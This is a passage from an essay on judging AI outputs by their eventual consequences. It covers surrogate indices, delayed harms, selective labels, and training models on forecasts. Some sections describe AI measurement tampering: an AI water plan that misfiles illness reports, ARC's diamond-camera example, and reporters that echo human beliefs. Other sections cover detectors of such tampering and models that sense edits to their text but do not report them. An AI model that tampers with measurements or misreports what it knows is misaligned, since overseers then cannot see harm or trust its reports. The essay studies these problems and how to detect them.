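Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a more careful way of using early measures, which they call surrogates. It combines two sets of data. One comes from an experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. The other covers different people, for whom researchers know the early measures and the long-term outcome but not who was treated. From this second set they estimate

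μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-term outcome Y among people with early measures s and background characteristics x. This is the surrogate index. The researchers then calculate the index for everybody in the experiment, and the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups is their estimate of the long-term effect.

In the simplest case, this is multiplication. Suppose records from many cities show that each extra contaminated sample per 1,000 is followed, a decade later, by 5 more cases of illness a year. If the water plan removes 4 contaminated samples per 1,000, the index predicts 20 fewer cases a year.

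The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that among people with the same early measures and background, the long-term outcome does not depend on whether they received the treatment. The water plan would violate this if the new doses killed the bacteria in the samples but also corroded the pipes. The CAST drugs probably violated it too, because a regular heartbeat produced by the drug was not as good a sign as a natural one. The method also assumes that the treatment was assigned at random, or as good as random, and that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Researchers cannot test surrogacy with only these two sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

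Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where they already had nine years of results. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. An estimate based only on employment in the first six quarters would have been 11.7 points, because the effect was large at first and then faded. A surrogate index based on the same six quarters and on data from three other places gave 6.1 points, but with only one quarter the index gave 1.1.

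The accuracy of the six-quarter estimate depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. When Athey and colleagues dropped it, the same data were consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. They recommend building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. That seems sensible for job training, where one programme resembles another.

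An index is less promising for outputs that can't be judged, because it learns from past cases how early signs relate to later results, and a plan that works in a way nobody understands may break that relationship. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those it came from. One gave the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. If the platform starts sending everybody a notification on day 7, more people will be active that day, but their activity will no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the estimate can also be wrong if something unmeasured affects both early and late outcomes, even when the treatment acts entirely through the early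 measures.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for platforms that can run only a few.

### Ten extra cases a year

Harm can also go unnoticed because it is small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose the water plan, from the start, adds 10 cases a year to the usual 500. If people fall ill independently, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22, so a year with 510 cases looks normal.

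How long would the city have to keep counting? A common standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that the test wrongly flags a harmless plan 5% of the time and correctly flags this one 80% of the time. To meet both requirements, the expected number of extra cases has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Over n years, the plan adds 10n cases, and the standard deviation of the total is √(500n), so

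10n = 2.80 × √(500n)

n = 2.80² × 500 / 10² ≈ 39 years.

After one year, the test would flag the plan only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a harmless plan.

This assumes the city knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the rate from one control city of the same size, chance affects both totals, so the variance of the difference doubles and the wait rises to about 78 years. If illness comes in outbreaks, the totals vary more and the wait is longer still. Halving the harm to 5 cases a year would quadruple the wait.

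Cities can shorten the wait by combining their records. Suppose one new city of the same size adopts the AI system's plan every week, and each city's earlier illness rate is known. After about 15 months, 64 cities would have adopted the plan, and together they would have 39 years' worth of data. Collecting that much data would still involve about 390 extra illnesses, but the cities could then drop the plan before the harm spread much further.

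This doesn't work when the harm is late. If the plan caused no harm until the pipes began to fail in year 11, more than 500 cities would have adopted it before the first extra case, no matter how well they shared their records. It also doesn't work if every city adopts the plan at once, because that leaves no control group.

People may also choose to use an AI system in different amounts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment that assigned people different types of chatbot. The type had no significant effect on them, but those who chose to use their chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or they may have used the chatbot more because they were already doing badly. The experiment did not randomise the amount of use, so a larger sample would not settle the question.

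### Harm that nobody could feel

The water plan makes 10 particular people ill each year, even if nobody can say who they are. Other harms are so thinly spread that no single output makes a noticeable difference to anyone. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. Once all 1,000 have pressed, the victims are in agony, yet no victim would have noticed if any one torturer had not pressed his button.

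It may seem to follow that none of them did any harm, and that the outcome criterion would clear 1,000 AI outputs that acted in the same way. But if V measures how good the world is after a given number of presses, then

V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)].

If the left side is a large loss, the steps on the right cannot all be zero, so at least some of the presses made the world worse, although nobody felt the difference. Parfit likewise suggested that a person's pain can get worse without the person noticing. Anyone who denies that some of the presses made the world worse has to give up the idea that a single number can represent how good a world is, and the outcome criterion assumes that it can.

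Small effects count, and they add up. If a language model pads its answers so that each takes a minute longer to read, a million answers waste almost two years of people's time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes less obvious effects that may build up over many conversations with chatbots, such as a loss of skills or shifts in how users see things.

Thresholds are harder for the criterion to handle. Suppose a river can safely dilute the waste from 100 factories, and an AI system has designed 150 that discharge into it. The river is poisoned, but it would still be poisoned if any one of those factories were missing. No single design made things worse, so by this criterion none of them is a failure, even though together they poisoned the river.

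Parfit argued that in such cases an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. The outcome criterion can likewise compare sets of outputs, and for AI the obvious set is often everything one model produces. A developer releases a model that then produces all the designs, so one can ask whether the world is worse than it would have been with a different model. This comparison evaluates the model but does not show which of the 150 designs to change.

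### When late correction is good enough

Late discovery matters less if little can go wrong in the meantime. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, no decision can cause a catastrophe, and the system cannot quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. If the world changes and the system starts to make mistakes, developers can train it on those mistakes before they add up to much harm.

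Christiano's target for such a system is to lose no more than an amount of order

ρk√T

compared with an aligned system, meaning one that acts as people would want. Here T is the total number of decisions, not the horizon. The symbol ρ stands for the most that a single decision can matter: the largest possible difference in expected utility between two outputs at one step, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. The latency k is the number of decisions between an output and the point at which training can make use of what it taught. If k is 1, developers can train on each decision before the system makes the next one.

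Suppose a system makes T = 1,000,000 decisions and ρ = 1. With k = 1, the loss is of order

1 × 1 × √1,000,000 = 1,000,

or about a thousandth of a unit per decision. With k = 1,000, it is of order 1,000,000. But a million decisions that each lose at most 1 can't lose more than 1,000,000 anyway, so the target guarantees nothing.

The loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so a system that runs for long enough will eventually have a small average loss. But this can take a very long time, because T has to be well above k². Suppose a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice a day and each takes a year to show its results. If training has to wait for those results, k is 365,000, and the target would start to limit the average loss meaningfully only after about 365,000 years. The target is only an upper limit, so actual losses might be much smaller. Christiano also points out that the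 mathematical guarantee behind the target applies to simpler models than neural networks, though he expects neural networks to behave similarly.

A shopping assistant comes close to the low-stakes setting, because a bad recommendation costs one customer some money and the customer usually finds out within days. The water plan is not low-stakes, because a single decision can ruin a city's pipes and retraining the system will not repair them.

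Christiano warns that low stakes for each decision do not make the whole situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there through many small steps if people didn't understand what it was doing and so couldn't evaluate each step. Retraining would not help, since developers can correct a mistake only if they can tell it was one.

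He also concedes that nobody can calculate the true differences in utility between outputs, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that people won't learn for years. He therefore settles for the weaker goal of a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can reasonably believe at the time. For the water plan, somebody would have to forecast the corrosion before the eleventh year.

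## What if nobody ever observes the consequences?

Even a large and immediate harm can go unnoticed. Suppose the water plan raises cases of illness from 500 a year under the old treatment to 700. The software that runs the plan also sorts the clinics' reports, and it files most stomach complaints under food poisoning, so the city's records show only 300 waterborne cases. The plan fails if failure depends on actual consequences, because there are 200 more cases a year, but it succeeds if failure depends on observed consequences, because the records show 200 fewer. If the software misfiled the remaining cases too, the observed result would be even better.

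The outcome criterion, as stated, depends on what happens, whether or not anyone observes it. A criterion based on observed consequences would be easier to apply, but under it, hiding an illness would be as good as preventing one, and the city could make any plan a success by no longer counting cases.

### Does a harm have to be felt?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues against the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you, which a defender of the observation-based criterion could appeal to. He considers a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. If the saying is right, the man suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. Nagel replies that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be hard to explain why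 the hurt is reasonable.

Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A carer satisfies his remaining desires, and he does not mind his condition, yet most people would call it a severe misfortune for him. Nagel concludes that a misfortune can lie in the contrast between how a person's life is and how it could have been. The outcome criterion similarly compares the world with a baseline that nobody experiences.

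Others hold that harm has to be felt. According to *MORALITY AND THE HUMAN CONDITION, #26* (2020), an essay on death, only present or future pain can harm a person, and people are deprived only if they experience the lack of what they expected. In *Death Notes for December 1*, a philosophy teacher at Pomona College reports that most of the students in a course also thought that something can't be bad for you if you don't experience it. They could answer Nagel that discovering a betrayal hurts because it shows a man that his friends may betray him again. But he would have reason to be upset even if he learned of it after those friends had died, so Nagel seems to have the better argument.

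The dispute makes no difference to the water plan, because people feel stomach cramps whether or not the clinic records them. The course notes discuss a smoker who gets cancer without knowing that cigarettes caused it. Even on the view that harm has to be felt, the cancer is bad for the smoker, and the cigarettes are bad because they cause it. So people on both sides would count all 700 cases. They would disagree about an AI assistant that showed a user's private messages to strangers without the user ever finding out. That disagreement is about V, the measure of how good a world is, and neither answer is a reason to judge outputs by what people record.

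A different defence is that a standard is useless if nobody can tell whether an output meets it. Lenman's cluelessness objection to consequentialism takes this form. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies that the objection should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles metaphysical realists, who hold that the world is the way it is regardless of what anyone believes. Being unable to prove that you aren't dreaming doesn't mean there is no fact about whether you are. Similarly, 200 extra people can fall ill even if nobody can ever show it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness* likewise argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether people can reliably track it.

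The comparison with scepticism is limited. Realism isn't meant to help people choose between two water plans, but they want a standard of failure partly for that purpose. Sceptical doubt also applies equally to all beliefs, while unseen harm gives an advantage to the outputs that hide the most. Dorsey's reply defends the outcome criterion as a definition of failure, but people applying it still have to find out what happened, and how they can do so depends on why the consequences are unobserved.

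### Decisions that hide their own results

Often the decision itself determines which outcomes people can observe. A judge in a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. If a defendant at home commits a new crime, the court will usually hear of it. A defendant in jail has no opportunity to commit one, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome they use to train or test a model.

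Suppose a judge has released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them have committed new crimes. An algorithm would also have released 700 people, but not quite the same ones:

| Who would release them | Defendants | New crimes if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 90 |
| Only the judge | 100 | 50 |
| Only the algorithm | 100 | Unknown, from 0 to 100 |
| Neither | 200 | Unknown |

Under the algorithm, between 90 and 190 defendants would have committed new crimes, compared with 140 under the judge. The algorithm might be much better or much worse than the judge, and a longer record from the same judge would not show which.

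Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with part of the problem by comparing judges. Courts assign cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and how people behave when lenient judges release them is evidence about similar people whom strict judges jail. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. But this approach provides little evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail. Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as racial inequity, although the paper found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

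Unobserved errors often harm different people than observed ones do. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved someone who then defaulted, the lender lost money and knew it. But no record showed the loss to an applicant who was refused and would have repaid. Similarly, when a shelf is empty, a shop has no record of the sales it loses.

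D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that a lender can estimate how AI advice changes the number of people wrongly refused loans without knowing how many were wrongly refused with or without it. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Officers working alone approve 600 people in one group, of whom 540 repay. Officers with AI advice approve 650 in the other, of whom 595 repay. Because the division is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The officers with AI advice approve 55 more of these people, so they must wrongly refuse about 55 fewer.

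The calculation assumes that whether someone repays depends only on whether they get the loan, not on how the officer decided or who else gets one. It also works only for decisions that people carry out. If the AI system had made recommendations that nobody followed, the lender could calculate only upper and lower bounds on how well the system would have done alone. With records from a single set of officers, the gap between the bounds is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused but the system would have approved.

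Sometimes the missing result exists and somebody could still find it. Suppose an AI system selects 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain for a definitive heart test, and 60 of them turn out to have the disease. If another 20 among the untested patients also have it, the hospital's records will suggest that the system caught every case, when it missed a quarter of them. Medical researchers call this verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. The hospital could reveal the error by testing a random sample of the other 800. No test would help in the bail case, because the crimes that jailed defendants might have committed if released never happened. A footnote in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but go unobserved from outcomes that occur only if the decision allows them.

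### When the prediction makes itself true

The problem is worst when a wrong prediction produces the evidence that seems to confirm it. Doctors who think a comatose patient will never wake may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which looks like confirmation, but nobody can tell from the death whether the patient would have woken.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited that treatment or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. Researchers used to count such patients as not having recovered, but a model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors limit treatment.

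For each of these patients, Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery if life support had continued. Models that were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different estimates for the others. Bringing a model closer to the experts on the uncertain cases generally made it less accurate on the known ones. Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth. This remedy would be even weaker for an unjudgeable output, since it fills in the missing consequences with the kind of expert judgement that the outcome criterion was meant to replace.

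A model can do the same thing to its own training data. In the setting of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model's score determines who is accepted, and the decision-maker sees results only for those people. If a lender's model wrongly gives low scores to everyone in one town, the lender will make no loans there and so will never see anyone there repay.

### Effects that nobody measures

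Consequences can also go unseen because nobody is looking for them. The city counts stomach illness, but it may have no figures on fish in the river downstream, or on how many residents have given up tap water because of the taste. AI developers have the same difficulty with the measurements they use for training. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a website that measures the time users spend there instead of their satisfaction, and a program that developers check against a few test cases instead of every possible input. More data on time spent would not reveal whether the users were satisfied.

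When nobody understands an output, it's hard to know what else to measure. Engineers who can't explain why the dose of disinfectant varies don't know whether to inspect the pipes, the river or the residents' teeth. They could use a broad measure such as total deaths, which would include fatal effects of every kind, but ordinary variation would hide a small effect, such as 50 extra deaths in a city that has about 9,000 a year.

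Gaps in the records matter most for rare disasters. Suppose a city has graded the harm from 990 of an AI system's 1,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 100, and each scored 1. It has no information about the other 10. The average harm must be between 0.99 and 1.99, so the gap hardly affects it. But the average among the worst 1% of outputs could be anything from 1 to 100, because the 10 unrecorded outputs might be the disastrous ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for extreme risks. It also works out which missing outcomes would narrow the range most for the money it costs to collect them, which is useful when an investigator can still find out what happened.

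### A camera that always shows the diamond

In the case of the misfiled clinic reports, the AI system's own actions changed the measurement. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known example of this problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that is too complicated for people to operate. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high score from that model.

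People can follow a simple action, such as closing a door. But the search may find a long sequence of actions that nobody understands, after which the video shows the diamond on its pedestal. The actions may have stopped a thief, or they may have let the thief take the diamond and then left a fake in its place or put a picture in front of the camera. The score is the same in each case, so the system can end up tampering with the camera even if nothing in it aims to deceive anyone.

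More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent ones. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat any number of cameras, and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. In ARC's online discussion of the report, one participant adds that as people assign harder tasks, faking the results may not get any harder, which would make tampering relatively more attractive.

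ARC's researchers also maintain in that discussion that there can be a clear fact about whether the diamond is still in the room even if nothing a person could do would reveal it. Ramana Kumar objected that a fact no observation could settle is not clear at all. The researchers replied that the designer of a simple toy world could specify exactly which of its features lead people to believe in diamonds, and then check whether those features are present, even if the people inside that world had no way to check. The outcome criterion takes the same view of unseen harm as the researchers take of the diamond.

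### Asking the model what it knows

ARC hopes that the predictor already contains the missing information. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. If people could get a truthful answer from it about whether the diamond is really there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. Researchers call the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

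The natural first attempt is to add a "reporter", a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the right answer, then use it on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports whether they are inside the vault. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

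On 1,000 simple training questions that people answer correctly, both reporters score 1,000, so we can't distinguish them by their training scores. Their answers differ only when a plan is complicated enough to fool people. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people answered even 10 of the training questions wrongly, in a way that a model could learn to predict, the direct translator would score 990 and the human simulator 1,000, so training would favour the human simulator.

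*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both points. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the facts of a situation, an AI system's decisions and its reward affect one another. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system's own model of the world makes most probable. If a system has enough capability and information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, which suggests that developers could make it honest by rewarding correct answers.

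If nobody observes the consequences, the reward can depend only on the evaluator's best guess about them. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's beliefs instead of reporting its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of system. No method that relies only on behaviour and treats all equally capable systems alike can guarantee an honest one.

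This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest reporters are likely. Nor does it rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings or make training favour the direct translator in some other way. One attempt, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn what an ideal evaluator would want. The proof also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. ARC considers a mismatch between their variables central to the problem, so the real task is harder in that respect than the one in the proof.

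Some evidence suggests that models contain information they don't report. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered 19 language models' answers while the models were still writing them. After a change, every model assigned lower probability to the words that followed, which is an internal sign that something was wrong. Yet almost none of the models reported tampering, and when one did mention the oddity, it attributed it to something innocent, such as a typing error. The changes were to the models' own text, not to a camera, but ARC wants to close the same gap between what a model registers and what it reports.

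### Looking for signs of tampering

Roger and colleagues built four sets of test problems for detecting altered measurements. One set consists of short programs about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three readings describe the vault's shine, hardness and contents. In some programs, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other lines of code fake the remaining two readings. A detector has to distinguish these programs from the ones in which the diamond is safe. It can learn from simple programs without tampering and from harder ones for which it has the readings but isn't told whether the diamond is still there.

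One of the better methods uses failed tampering. When some readings show a diamond and others don't, something has probably interfered with them. A model's internal signs of that interference may also appear when tampering succeeds and all the readings agree. On most test sets, methods like this beat simple alternatives but did worse than a detector trained on the correct answers. They helped least on the most realistic task, deciding whether a program that passes its tests really works. In all of these tests, the researchers created the false readings themselves, so no AI system had looked for ways to avoid detection.

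Detectors that look only at sensor data can also have trouble with false readings that agree with each other. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested ways to detect an attacker who falsifies a city's pedestrian counts. Most modern detectors worked against crude falsification, but those that search only for statistical irregularities did much worse when the false counts were consistent across sensors. All the detectors were slow to detect an attacker who shifted the counts gradually over 30 days, because the change in any one hour was smaller than the normal variation.

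*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC's follow-up to its report, suggests asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but that explanation no longer holds. Developers would find the explanation for a model's predictions in cases without tampering, then test whether it still applies in a new case. They would not need to know what the tampering looked like. ARC acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of an explanation yet, and that finding explanations for large models may be impossible.

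Simpler versions of the idea already exist. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors that flag unusual patterns inside a model. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways of testing them.

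## Can an AI be trained on the eventual consequences of its outputs?

Suppose the clinics report honestly and the city learns how many people fell ill under the water plan. A developer could then base a reward on that number without needing an expert to judge the plan. But to train on such results, the developer must also trace each one to the output that caused it, repeat the process often enough for luck to average out, and get each result soon enough to make many updates.

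### Which output gets the credit?

Researchers call the tracing problem credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes it as the core bottleneck, one that worsens as models move from single answers to long tasks. If illness rises in the eleventh year of the water plan, the cause could be any of thousands of decisions about doses, repairs and staffing, including some the AI system had no part in.

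The usual methods give most of the credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward that arrives 500 decisions later counts for only

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

of its full value. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, looked for an alternative for recommendation systems, where a result may appear hundreds or thousands of interactions after the decision that led to it. In their method, a language model explains which earlier events plausibly contributed to the result, and those events share the reward. On two standard test environments this worked much better than a common training algorithm, and the gains were largest when rewards came latest.

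For the water plan, though, the language model would have to explain how a varying dose of disinfectant made people ill. If no engineer understands the plan, nobody can check the explanation.

### A hundred updates, ten years apart

Time is a harder limit. Suppose a system needs 100 successive updates, each based on the results of the version before it. If every result takes ten years, training takes

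100 × 10 = 1,000 years.

Trying plans in many cities at once would make each result more reliable, but the results would still take ten years to arrive. The standard deviation of the yearly total would fall from about 22 cases for one city to about 2.2 for the average over 100 independent cities.

More reliable results can reduce the number of updates, up to a point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, use a formula from earlier research for the number of updates K that training needs when each update draws on B samples:

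K = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B).

K_min is the number of updates that training would need even with unlimited samples, and B_crit is the batch size at which it needs twice that many. If K_min is 100, training takes 200 updates at B_crit, 110 at ten times that size, and never fewer than 100 at any size. In experiments on mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that models learned about equally well from each sample with 64 to 1,024 prompts per update, but not with 2,048 or 4,096.

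Theoretical work also suggests that one huge round of trials will not always be enough. In *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) studied learners that get their feedback in rounds, as in clinical trials where doctors wait for a whole group's results before assigning the next group's treatments. They prove that for some problems, the number of rounds needed for efficient learning must grow with the size of the problem, even if the feedback contains no noise. The growth they prove is extremely slow, however, so their result does not show that any realistic problem needs a hundred rounds.

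A developer might try to save time by starting a new group of cities every month, but the first 100 updates would all learn from plans by the original, untrained system. The first results would arrive after ten years and the rest would follow monthly, so the hundredth update would come after a little over 18 years. The group used for that update would have started in the ninth year, before the system was first updated. Nobody would yet have seen how an updated system's plans turn out.

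The wait matters so much because it multiplies:

| Wait for each result | Time for 100 successive updates |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 21 days |
| 1 day | 100 days |
| 90 days | 25 years |
| 10 years | 1,000 years |

Some companies already train models on real consequences that appear quickly. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company, which makes coding software, turns users' interactions with its model into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. These rewards can reflect a programmer's reaction to a suggestion, but not a fault that the suggested code causes a year later.

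Researchers can avoid a long wait by training on forecasts of events that resolve quickly, simulating the consequences, or building an artificial world they can replay.

### Forecasts that the news settles

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to estimate the probability of events in the news. They collected articles published up to a past date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen afterwards. The model could use only those articles to make its forecasts. A separate model, which had no access to the forecasts, used later sources to determine each outcome, and the researchers discarded questions without a clear answer. All the events took place after Qwen's original training data ended, so its knowledge of the outcomes could not have come from that data.

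A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of

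0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If the same person exaggerates and says 90%, the expected score gets worse, rising to 0.25.

Turtel and colleagues tested the model with the Brier score but trained it with the log score, another proper scoring rule. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes severely. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 80% scores −1.6 and a forecast of 99% scores −4.6. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced the ones that scored above the average of the four. Training used 5,120 questions in batches of 32, which made 160 updates. The events had already happened, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the results.

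They then tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, it had been barely better than always answering 50%. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events happened, fell by half, from 0.218 to 0.104. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which had a Brier score of 0.211.

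Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, repeated the exercise with a larger model and questions that took 7 to 90 days to resolve. Training improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.204, so training more than doubled the model's lead over this strategy. The researchers also compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. All five favour honest probabilities, but they produced models with different strengths. For example, training on the log score led to the lowest calibration error, while training on the Brier score led to the best Brier score. Even when a result is a yes or no, what a system learns depends on how developers turn that result into a reward.

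Models can also learn to gather their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training but blocked anything published after each question's cutoff date. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to make fewer searches.

All of these experiments used past events. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening, their system issued 500 questions, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in a city would fall within a certain range. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The next evening, the system looked up the answers, calculated the rewards and updated the models. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

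The questions were meant to resolve within a day, but over five days of observation the system couldn't retrieve answers to 36% of them on schedule, and it discarded those questions. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some sources published late. If such events differ from the rest, the models learn less about them. Han and colleagues regard longer delays as an unsolved problem.

A single result can also be misleading. Events with a true probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten, and each time a forecast of 20% scores better than the correct forecast of 70%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based only on outcomes are noisy and give little information about which steps helped. They can also encourage reasoning that rationalises what happened. Training on thousands of questions averages out much of the luck, so actual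 outcomes can still teach a model to give good probabilities.

When the model makes a forecast of 70%, nobody can tell for certain just by reading it that 40% would have been worse. The experiments show that training can improve such forecasts without anyone scoring the reasoning behind them. But the outcomes being forecast were simple facts that anyone could look up within about three months. A water plan's effect on a city's health can't be looked up, because it depends on how healthy the city would have been without the plan.

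### Why a plan is harder to score than a forecast

A forecast largely avoids the baseline problem because it rarely changes the event. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, we can also score a forecast of 30%, because it would have rained anyway. Because we can use one result to score every possible forecast, Turtel and colleagues could compare four forecasts of the same event and train a new model on old news.

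A plan is meant to change what happens, so the result can be used to score only the plan the city adopted. Old records cover only the results of plans that cities have already tried, so they may be little help in judging a plan that works in a new way.

Asking for a forecast of each plan's results does not solve the problem. Suppose an adviser thinks that plan A has a 60% chance of working and plan B has a 5% chance. The council will adopt whichever plan the adviser rates higher, then grade the adviser's forecast for that plan with the Brier score. If the adviser is honest, the council adopts plan A, and the expected score is

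0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the adviser claims that plan A has only a 1% chance of success, the council adopts plan B. The adviser's honest 5% forecast for plan B then has an expected score of about 0.05, which is much better. The adviser gains by steering the city towards a plan that will almost certainly fail, and nobody tests the lie about plan A.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) discusses a known remedy. The council chooses at random, gives every plan at least a small chance, and adjusts the adviser's reward to allow for those chances. The adviser then does best by forecasting honestly, but the council must sometimes adopt a plan that it expects to be worse. Wang and Pfeiffer propose grading forecasts against a proxy instead, such as independent evidence that the council already has. The council can then always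 adopt the plan that looks best, but the adviser's reward no longer depends on what the plan does.

Some forecasts do influence events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to prevent them. If the government acts whenever the forecast probability is above 50%, and its measures always work, then a high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so no forecast can be correct. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each policy, but only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked against what happens.

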